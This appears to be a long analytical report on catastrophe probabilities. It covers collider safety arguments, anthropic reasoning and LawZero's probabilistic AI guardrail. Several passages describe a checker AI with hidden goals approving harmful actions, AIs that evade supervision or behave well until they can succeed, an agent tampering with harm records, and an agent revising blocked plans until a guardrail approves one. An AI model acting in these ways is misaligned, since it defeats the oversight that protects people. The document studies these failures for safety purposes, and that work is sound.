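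A more realistic example is the calculation by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz that the risk from strangelets at RHIC was below two in a billion per year. They started from cosmic-ray collisions in open space and followed the resulting strangelets as magnetic fields slowed them and new stars absorbed them, then used the observed rate of exploding stars to limit how often this could happen. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. If the chance of disaster were one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw would add three in a million to the risk, or 1,500 times the calculated limit.

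The limit was also less reassuring than it sounded. Dar and his co-authors wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that their bounds allow a high probability of destroying the Earth during such a run. At a risk of two in a billion per year, that probability would be 63%. Even one year at that rate would mean 13 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive.

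To gauge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues look at retractions and at errors in calculations, models and theories. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was too low because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

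These cases are a loose guide to the chance that a safety argument fails. Most rounding errors don't overturn a conclusion, and an argument built on worst-case assumptions can still hold despite some mistakes. But simple errors can also go unnoticed through many checks. In 2007, one of the LHC's magnet units exploded in a test because of a design mistake that four engineering reviews had missed.

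The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of it. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider this too bold to assume without a substantive argument.

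However, a flaw in the safety case only takes us back to what we would believe about the collider without that case. If only the astrophysical calculation is wrong, a disaster still requires extra dimensions of a suitable kind, black holes that don't evaporate and some way for them to lose their charge. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of one in ten, one in 1,000 and one in ten, each assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of disaster at no more than one in 100,000. Those numbers are guesses too, and they leave out dangers nobody has imagined, but beside them 0.15% doesn't look especially bold.

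Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion should be kept, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

### How much a second argument helps

If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both fail once in a million cases. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when the arguments fail, using two arguments instead of one reduces the risk from flawed arguments from one in a million to one in a billion. But the same flaw can affect both arguments, just as a common cause can disable several safety systems in a reactor. If 5% of flaws are shared, both arguments fail about once in 20,000 cases, and the risk falls only to about one in 20 million.

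The layers of the black-hole argument rest on fairly different physics, so they are less likely to share a theoretical flaw. The people assessing the risk were less independent, since all five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in its theory division. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* adds that disinterested experts were hard to find because about half the world's particle physicists did research at CERN.

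*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* suggests giving someone the job of finding flaws in the safety case. In everyday research, scientists can ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the Earth is at stake. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga took on this job uninvited in 2008. Giddings and Mangano replied to some but not all of his arguments.

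### Could we have seen anything else?

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival, which the cosmic-ray argument treats as evidence, proves very little by itself. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region that had escaped.

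Black holes and strangelets would leave evidence elsewhere. The other planets in the solar system have kept their normal masses and orbits for 4.6 billion years, and many stars are older than 10 billion years. But vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so we could not see it coming.

For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space survive for a time *t* with probability *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>, and habitable planets form at a rate *f*(*t*), then the formation dates that observers find are distributed in proportion to

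*f*(*t*) *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>.

When τ is small, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers. The Earth formed rather late, which would be surprising if catastrophes were frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that τ is above 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and above 1.1 billion with 99.9%. They combined this with the RHIC panel's estimate that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. Because the argument behind that last figure could be wrong, the flawed-argument formula implies that nobody should take it at face value.

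In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made the broader claim that records systematically understate the frequency of events that could have wiped out the observers. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had used a similar model. Suppose a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Worlds where life survives will typically show an eruption in only one period out of 11, so their records understate the true rate by a factor of 5.5.

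Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should adjust their estimates. Survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Take a world that has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and compare a true rate of one in two with a rate of one in 11:

| | Rate of one in 2 | Rate of one in 11 | Which rate the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
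| Chance that life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | One in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | One in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | One in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

Someone who counted one eruption in 11 periods on a world in no danger would also favour the lower rate by 72 to 1, so the two effects of survival cancel out. Thomas adds that a Martian who studied the Earth's record would reach the same estimate, and that learning "I am from Earth, not Mars" gives no information about volcanoes. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues similarly that if the colour of the sky depended on past catastrophes, someone who already had the historical record would learn nothing more from it.

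Thomas's case is convincing if our own existence counts as ordinary evidence, but philosophers dispute that. Some would reason as if they were a random person among all those who ever live. This favours worlds with fewer people, and therefore earlier catastrophes. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about a coin toss would then depend on how many people the toss affected.

The dispute makes little difference to the bound for vacuum decay. Thomas treats survival as ordinary evidence and gets a 95% lower limit on τ of about 4.5 billion years, less than twice Tegmark and Bostrom's. But if Thomas is right, Ord and colleagues are wrong to cite RHIC's neglect of observation selection as a demonstrated flaw in its safety argument that was found only after five years of operation.

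The LHC's own safe running is weak evidence. Even if every year since its launch in 2008 is counted, the rule of three only puts the annual risk below about one in six. The strong evidence comes from nature's much longer record, which new technologies often lack. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude from their bound engineered microbes and other dangers that become possible only once people develop the technology.

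### Theories that predict the same quiet past

No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers can estimate the risk by tracking orbits and dating craters. Each observation narrows the estimate, whatever people believed at the start. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay, calls such a probability *canonical*. It argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is only *partially identified*, an economists' term for a quantity that the data narrow to a range but not to a single value.

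The essay compares worldviews to programming languages. An explanation that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another, so people who prefer short programs will have different priors if they use different languages. If translating between two languages takes 10 bits each way, their odds on the same theory can differ by a factor of up to 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. More data would normally shrink the disagreement. But if the theory and its rival both predict an uneventful past, the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and the disagreement remains, even after "a thousand years" of safe AI.

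That is true of some theories but not others. Here is how strongly uneventful years favour a theory in which catastrophe is impossible over several alarming ones:

| Annual chance of catastrophe in the alarming theory | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 to 1 | 38,000 to 1 | Over 10<sup>45</sup> to 1 |
| 1% | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 23,000 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.01 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
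| Zero until AI passes some threshold | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The essay is right about the bottom row as long as AI stays below the threshold, and roughly right about the other rows over a decade. A thousand years without the event would be strong evidence against a constant annual risk of 1%.

Theories can also differ about what happens before a catastrophe. Suppose an alarming theory predicts that AI systems will try to evade supervision in one test out of ten, and a reassuring one predicts one in 1,000. A single attempt favours the alarming theory by 100 to 1, while 50 clean tests favour the reassuring one by about 185 to 1. In a real case, the LHC Safety Assessment Group used measurements of the particles RHIC produced to limit how many strangelets the LHC could make. But a theory that a dangerous AI would behave well until it could succeed also predicts clean tests, so those tests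 can't count against it.

The essay's other objection is that people may read the same sign in opposite ways. If a new model finds many unknown software flaws, one side may see evidence that abilities are growing faster than our control over them, and the other a warning that will lead to better regulation. This is a difficulty, but the two sides have now made different predictions about the next few years, and one of them will prove closer. The essay proposes that rivals agree in advance on an early sign and on what it would mean. All these comparisons assume that one of the theories considered is true, which is called *realizability*.

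The definition of the event can also cause some of the disagreement. No finite period of observation can settle whether humanity has suffered a "permanent loss" of its potential, because humanity might recover later. Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing an event with a deadline and a measurable outcome. The existential risk tournament's definition of extinction, for example, was fewer than 5,000 survivors.

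### Scenario writers and underwriters

Nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe they haven't thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a routine for imagining new AI disasters and estimating their risk. One group writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. Because the groups are separate, nobody judges the likelihood of their own scenario. The organisers add these estimates to those for events that have happened, publish the result and start again with a new scenario.

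The model for this is an American government programme that asks insurers about imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta. Insurers know which buildings and workers they cover nearby, so they can give a useful answer. But the programme mainly asks about losses, which are much easier to estimate than the chance of such an attack.

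Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that analysts who ignore imagined events will underestimate the expected losses. They use the underwriters' estimates as the standard in their proof, and they assume that any errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. They acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality if the catastrophe never happens. If underwriters consistently overestimate vivid scenarios, each new one makes the total less accurate. Overlapping scenarios can also inflate the total. Ten versions of a nerve-gas attack on a subway, each given a chance of one in 10,000, would add up to one in 1,000 even if they all described the same danger.

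Carpenter and colleagues also worry that analysts who have worked through many scenarios will become overconfident about the ones they haven't considered. One check would be to have two teams write scenarios separately and compare their lists, as testers do with software flaws. If most of one team's scenarios are absent from the other's list, many more are probably missing from both.

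## A guardrail that blocks actions by their predicted probability of harm

An AI guardrail would have to automatically estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause an unprecedented disaster. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to existing AI models.

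### Scientist AI

The guardrail is one of three uses that Bengio and colleagues proposed for Scientist AI in 2025. The others are speeding up scientific research and helping to design more capable AI safely. The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 5% probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

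Using one AI to check another helps only if the checker is honest, since a checker with its own goals could deliberately approve a harmful action. LawZero's training method is meant to prevent this. It treats measurements, outputs of computer code and mathematical proofs as facts, and turns everything else into a record of who said what. The Predictor then learns to explain why someone wrote that the Earth is flat, rather than to write such things itself. Training also rewards the Predictor only for fitting a fixed set of data, never for what happens after it answers.

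In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. That decision is easy because 30% is so high, but it is harder when the estimate is one in a million.

### The harm bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a guardrail could limit the risk of harm when no one knows which theory of the world is true. Suppose the guardrail considers several theories, one of which is true. If every theory puts the chance of an action causing harm below 1%, then the true chance is below 1%. But if the guardrail considered every conceivable theory, at least one would predict harm from any given action, and the guardrail would block everything.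 It therefore has to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one.

Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data come in. For the true theory,

posterior weight = prior weight × *P*<sub>true</sub>(data) / *P*<sub>mix</sub>(data).

Here *P*<sub>true</sub>(data) is the probability of the data under the true theory, and *P*<sub>mix</sub>(data) is the average of the data's probability over all theories, weighted by their priors.

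The true theory loses weight only when the mixture predicted the data better than it did. That can happen by luck, but not often. If the true theory generates the data, the average value of *P*<sub>mix</sub>/*P*<sub>true</sub> is

Σ *P*<sub>true</sub> × (*P*<sub>mix</sub>/*P*<sub>true</sub>) = Σ *P*<sub>mix</sub> ≤ 1.

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 or more. So at any given time, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory still has at least a twentieth of its prior weight. Ville's inequality extends this to all times at once, so the chance that the true theory's weight *ever* falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

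The guardrail therefore keeps every theory whose posterior weight is at least some cut-off α. (The exact rule keeps a few more, which only makes it more cautious.) If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does,

*P*(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest *P*(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

The guardrail blocks an action if the right-hand side exceeds a threshold *C*. The proof covers agents whose actions affect which data they collect. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent data from a fixed source, where the true theory eventually outweighs all the others, but it doesn't specify how much data this takes.

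### The cost of a tiny probability

A disaster can happen because the bound fails, which has a probability of at most δ, or because the guardrail allows an action with a true risk of up to *C*. The risk from one action is at most *C* + δ. For *N* actions it is at most *NC* + δ, with δ added only once because it limits the probability that the bound ever fails. Guaranteeing a risk of at most one in a million requires δ to be below one in a million, however low *C* is.

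If there are 1,024 equally likely theories and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Lowering δ to one in a million lowers the limit on α to about one in a billion, so a rival theory drops out only once the data favour the true theory by about a billion to one.

Ruling out a rival theory takes a lot of data when harm is rare. Suppose an action's true risk is one in a million, and the estimate from a rival theory is one in 10,000. Eliminating the rival would take about 210,000 harmless trials of that action. Until then, a guardrail with a threshold of one in 100,000 would block the action, so the trials would have to come from somewhere else.

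Real theories of the world are not equally likely, and there are far more than 1,024 of them. A common choice is a prior weight of about 2<sup>−*k*</sup> for a theory that takes *k* bits to write down. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, its prior weight is about 10<sup>−301</sup>. With δ at one in a million, α must be below about 10<sup>−307</sup>.

Suppose a rival theory matches the true theory except that it predicts one particular new action will cause a disaster. If describing the exception takes 50 extra bits, the rival has about 10<sup>−15</sup> times the weight of the true theory. No data can count against the exception until somebody tries the action. The rival's weight is far above the cut-off, so the guardrail keeps the rival and blocks the action. It would block almost any other new action for the same reason.

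Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. A guardrail could instead average over all theories, which would give the strange rival theory almost no influence. But it would then lose the guarantee, because the true theory might also have little weight.

Calculating the weights is another open problem. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate them with a neural network. For the guardrail to apply a cut-off of one in a billion, the network would have to get weights of that size roughly right, and checking this is much like the problem the guardrail was meant to solve.

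One advantage of a low cut-off is that the guardrail can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when someone records harm fit the data equally well, and a low enough cut-off keeps both theories. The guardrail can then block the tampering if the first theory also counts it as harm.

### The exploding bandit

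Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. Each of the ten arms had a random list of ten features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features paid off, so there were 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. Each reward was the arm's average plus normally distributed noise.

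If a reward exceeded a certain level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. Otherwise it lasted up to 25 steps. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, which were also the most likely to explode. These were the results over 10,000 episodes:

| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability (which a real guardrail would not know) | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
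| Average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Highest among the theories kept, α near 0 | Few deaths, but it refused almost every action |
| Highest among the theories kept, α near 1 | Few refusals and frequent deaths |
| Estimate of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as α near 0 |

Even a perfect estimate does not help much if the threshold is too high. If each of the 25 actions in an episode had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent would die in 93% of episodes.

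In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random and nothing blocked its choices, so that the researchers could compare the guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities. When α was high, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, because it kept little more than the single most plausible theory, which can easily be wrong. The theorem gives no protection at such values of α, because it guarantees only that the estimate is high enough at least 1 − 1,024α of the time, which is below zero once α exceeds about 0.001.

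The probabilities in these tests were very high for catastrophic risks. Counting deaths could not have tested much smaller ones, because 10,000 episodes contain at most 250,000 actions, which would cause 0.25 deaths on average if each had a one-in-a-million risk. Researchers could instead calculate the true probability of an explosion, which is one in a million for an arm whose average reward is 4.75 standard deviations below the explosion level. A theory that puts that arm's average one standard deviation too high overestimates the risk by a factor of about 87, so using the highest estimate would probably reduce the reward far more at this level of risk than it did in the experiment.

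### If none of the theories is true

In the experiment, the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates. The harm bound also requires this condition, called *realizability*, and nobody knows whether it holds in the real world.

Without it, learning can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues prove that in such a case the weights swing infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

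In better-behaved cases, the data favour whichever theory best predicts the record overall, and rare harms have little effect on that overall performance. A theory that puts a disaster at one in a million when the truth is one in 10,000 loses very little on the log score per trial on average. A slightly better forecast of something common, such as daily electricity demand, would more than make up for that loss.

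*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique from July 2026, argues that nobody can check realizability independently of the guarantee. Checking it would require verifying that one of the system's theories models the world correctly wherever harm is at stake, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The critique does not call this a refutation, and it describes the mathematical gaps as tractable in principle.

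It is right about the proof, but it goes a little too far in concluding that the bound then offers nothing. The guardrail uses the highest estimate among the theories it keeps, so its estimate is high enough whenever at least one theory's estimate is at or above the true probability of harm, even if all the theories are false. Engineers can also refute a set of theories by finding that all of them predict ordinary events badly. But they can't confirm that the set covers a kind of harm that has never occurred.

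*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, defends realizability by making the set of theories as broad as possible. The set includes any causal model that a computer program of any length can express, which should cover every known scientific model. This makes realizability much more plausible, but in such a broad set the true theory may need a very long program and so have a tiny prior weight. The 2024 bound would then block almost everything new.

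### A theorem about hidden goals

The main theorem of the 2026 paper instead bounds the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would keep approving steps towards some disaster. That chance is at most *R* × *C*<sub>bad</sub>, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training error, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training could multiply this share.

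Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny, because a serious disaster would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which can happen only if the guardrail misjudges all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

They call these numbers illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. This caution is justified because a shared cause could change the answer as drastically as it does for a reactor's cooling systems. If one Predictor in 1,000 had a faulty model of depression that led it to misjudge all of those turns, *R* would be at least one in 1,000.

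They expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be modest because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it should not directly favour dangerous Predictors. Nobody can calculate either number directly, but researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

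The theorem does not cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or larger systems that use the Predictor to act. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as "not an absolute guarantee". For rare disasters, honest mistakes are the most important of these exclusions, because one wrongly approved change to a power grid's software might be enough to cause a blackout, even if the Predictor has no hidden goal.

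### What happens to small probabilities

Several other details of the 2026 paper affect how its guardrail handles rare harm. The guardrail calculates how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the *log-odds* of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues use this increase instead of comparing *p* with a fixed limit so that the guardrail measures only the risk that the answer adds.

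For small probabilities, the rise in log-odds is approximately the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a million raises the log-odds by 6.9, while an answer that raises it from 10% to 20% raises the log-odds by only 0.8. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would therefore withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds 100,000 times as much risk.

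The paper also clips probabilities at a minimum ε, because the log-odds of zero are infinite. It does not specify a value for ε, which determines how small a risk the guardrail can respond to. If ε were one in a million, the rise from one in a billion to one in a million would count as no rise.

Small increases can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each answer's effect does not limit the total effect, so designers have to check or assume separately that the total is limited.

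The definition of danger and the safety bound are both based on ideal reasoning from the system's data (the *ideal posterior*), not on the actual risk. Suppose a power grid has a weakness that leaves no trace in the data. Ideal reasoning might put the risk of a blackout at one in a billion when it is really one in 100. A Predictor that also estimated one in a billion would not count as dangerous.

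The paper also requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, on the grounds that the laws of nature do not change. That assumption is safe for physics, but predicting blackouts also depends on more practical matters, such as how operators respond to a novel attack. At that level, a new mechanism may have no past counterpart, like the spreading software in the insurance example.

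Finally, the paper argues that with enough computing power the Predictor will seldom be overconfident, meaning that it gives a probability very close to 0 or 1 when the ideal posterior is less certain. This claim is about the average over the queries it receives. Bengio and colleagues accept that after any finite amount of training, some unusual queries may still get overconfident answers, and they suggest wider safety margins where the stakes are high. An agent that keeps revising a blocked plan until it passes is, in effect, searching for those queries. The 2024 paper already listed this as an unsolved problem.

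### Experiments so far

LawZero does not appear to have published a test of the guardrail. In late November 2026, its research page listed one experimental study, on whether language models can detect that someone has disturbed their internal activations.

The nearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues. They gave four AI agents a set of digital office tasks, with and without a language-model guardrail that blocked actions it predicted to be risky. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

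| Model behind the agent | Safety score, without → with guardrail | Task completion, without → with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77 → 85 | 84 → 82 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 70 → 72 | 88 → 88 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64 → 75 | 86 → 77 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73 → 78 | 90 → 85 |

The guardrail made all four agents safer but required about six times as much text processing. Results were worse in simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

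Zhao and colleagues also fed the guardrail false predictions. When they inverted every prediction, the Qwen agent's safety score on the office tasks rose to 90, higher than with the real predictions, but its task completion fell to 14. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a good safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail's predictions are right unless the agent also completes its tasks.

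### Which evidence could test the guardrail

An operator could check the guardrail's forecasts of minor mishaps, such as lost files or failed updates, by logging them and counting how many mishaps happened. Ten million actions with a stated risk of one in a million each should produce about ten mishaps, which is enough to reveal an error of a factor of three. Blocked actions have no outcomes, though, so the operator would have to run a sample of them in an isolated copy of the system to find out how many were safe.

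Engineers could check the estimated probability of a blackout by testing each step that would lead to it. Suppose the world model's estimate is one in a million because a blackout would require a faulty update, a failed backup and a slow response by operators, each with a probability of one in 100 given the earlier steps. About 2,500 trials of each step would check the product to within about 35%, whereas a direct test would take about eight million trials. The trials of the backup have to include the faulty update. This method also doesn't test any chain of events that the world model left out.

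An accident record could eventually be used to check lower probabilities. By the rule of three, a billion independent guarded actions without a catastrophe would put the average risk per action below three in a billion. But that record is available only after deployment, and it reflects the agent and the guardrail together. If the agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, a useless guardrail would have the same record as a good one. Operators could learn more from near misses, and extrapolate from them to somewhat larger accidents if both arise in the same way. Jones and colleagues forecast language model behaviour about 100 times beyond their data, which is a reasonable guide to how far such extrapolation has been tested.

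Engineers could use importance sampling or splitting on a simulated grid to estimate risks of one in a billion, then compare the results with the world model's estimates. Agreement would show only that the world model matches the simulator. Red-teamers could also search the simulator for harmful actions that the guardrail approves. Even one such action can reveal a serious error. If the guardrail put the action's risk at one in a million and it blacks out the grid in a tenth of the runs, either the guardrail or the simulator is badly wrong. A search that finds no such actions does not provide a probability of harm.

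Experts can't check the guardrail's probability estimates much below 5%, the most extreme level that the usual seed questions test. They could be more useful reading the guardrail's reasons. The 2026 design includes an Explainer, which lists the statements behind an estimate. A grid engineer might notice that the list is missing a cause of blackouts.

Physical arguments can sometimes show that the possible harm is limited without using the world model. If an agent controls a single small generator, and the grid is built to survive losing it, then switching it off should not cause a blackout, whatever the guardrail predicts. The probability of harm that such an argument supports depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding partly independent controls of this general kind to the Predictor's assessments. Physical limits are much harder to find for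 an agent that writes software or talks to people.

The most direct test would use an artificial world with known probabilities, where researchers can check estimates of one in a billion by counting and even lower ones by calculation. They could adapt the exploding bandit for this fairly easily by raising the explosion level until most actions have a risk of about one in a million, then adding a second cause of explosions that none of the 1,024 theories includes. If that cause produced an explosion once in 1,000 uses of one arm, they could measure how far the guardrail underestimates the risk when realizability fails, and how many explosions occur before it starts blocking that arm.

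## Whether safety rules should rest on probabilities that cannot be validated

The designers of a guardrail have to decide when it blocks an action, even if nobody can check its estimates for the worst disasters. They could set a limit on the predicted probability of harm, such as the 1 in 100,000 in the power-grid example. They could also base the decision on something easier to check, such as what the AI system can do.

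### The case for a numerical limit

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. This would need a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Ideally, society would decide together how much risk is acceptable. Aircraft and nuclear plants already have to meet very strict standards, and an AI system that could do as much damage should meet standards at least as strict.

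They don't think testing alone can provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. That is a good argument for theory, but bridge engineers could also test their theory by counting collapsed bridges.

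Another argument for stating probabilities is that the decision to release a model already implies one. Companies decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $1 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the company weighs costs against benefits and releases the model, it is acting as if the chance of a catastrophe were below one in 1,000. Stating that probability would let other people dispute it. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that a higher risk is acceptable.

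The company does need some view on whether the chance is above or below one in 1,000, but it doesn't follow that anyone can reliably distinguish one in a million from one in 100,000.

### Problems with letting the number decide

Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are very unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about possible attackers.

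A numerical limit also rewards low estimates. If a calculation has six steps, and analysts halve the result at each one by choosing the more favourable of two defensible assumptions, the final estimate will be 64 times lower. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check companies' estimates, or require companies to use different assessors for different steps.

Without a combined limit, a company could also divide one danger into ten smaller ones and meet the limit on each. American regulators used to limit each of three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

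A further problem is that the agent a guardrail checks can keep proposing new plans. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000. If the agent submits one such plan, the guardrail will almost certainly reject it. If the agent submits 3,000 dangerous variations and the guardrail's errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one gets through. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm and just keeps revising its plan until the guardrail approves it.

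For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a risk limit should inform decisions but not determine them. They would use it mainly to help set *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. A regulator might first decide how much additional risk of a biological attack is acceptable. Analysts would then estimate how good a model has to be at biology before the added risk exceeds that limit, and the company would test its models for that level of ability. The company could also use the risk limit directly, for example by notifying its board whenever a risk estimate exceeds it. If estimates became more reliable, the limit could play a larger role in decisions.

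This is a sensible compromise, but it still depends on the unreliable estimate. If the analysts are wrong by a factor of 1,000 about how dangerous an ability is, the company will test for the wrong level of ability. The advantage is that experts can argue about the level once, in public, instead of relying on a fresh estimate for every decision.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators use their numbers

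Manufacturers can't show by test flights that an airliner meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They instead calculate the failure rate from component data and fault trees, but the calculation isn't enough on its own.

In guidance from 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration told designers to assume that any single part could fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure. Since 2024, its rules have explicitly required that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer therefore can't justify leaving out a backup by calculating that the main part fails only once in ten billion hours.

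The 1988 guidance did not apply the probability calculation to software, because nobody could say how many errors remained in a finished program. Software developers instead have to follow a process of reviews and tests that doesn't use a probability and is stricter when a failure would be more serious. This is probably the part of aviation practice most relevant to AI, since AI is software.

Design rules that require backups can also fail if a manufacturer misjudges how serious a malfunction would be. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX malfunctioned. It therefore rated the malfunction as less than catastrophic and let the function rely on a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

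Nuclear regulators also combine numbers with other requirements. British regulators treat an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. American regulators have safety goals for the risk to people living near a plant, but use them mainly to judge whether reactors in general need new requirements.

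An American nuclear operator can use a probabilistic risk assessment to support a request to change its plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small. But the change must also preserve several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects. NRC inspectors also visit the plant.

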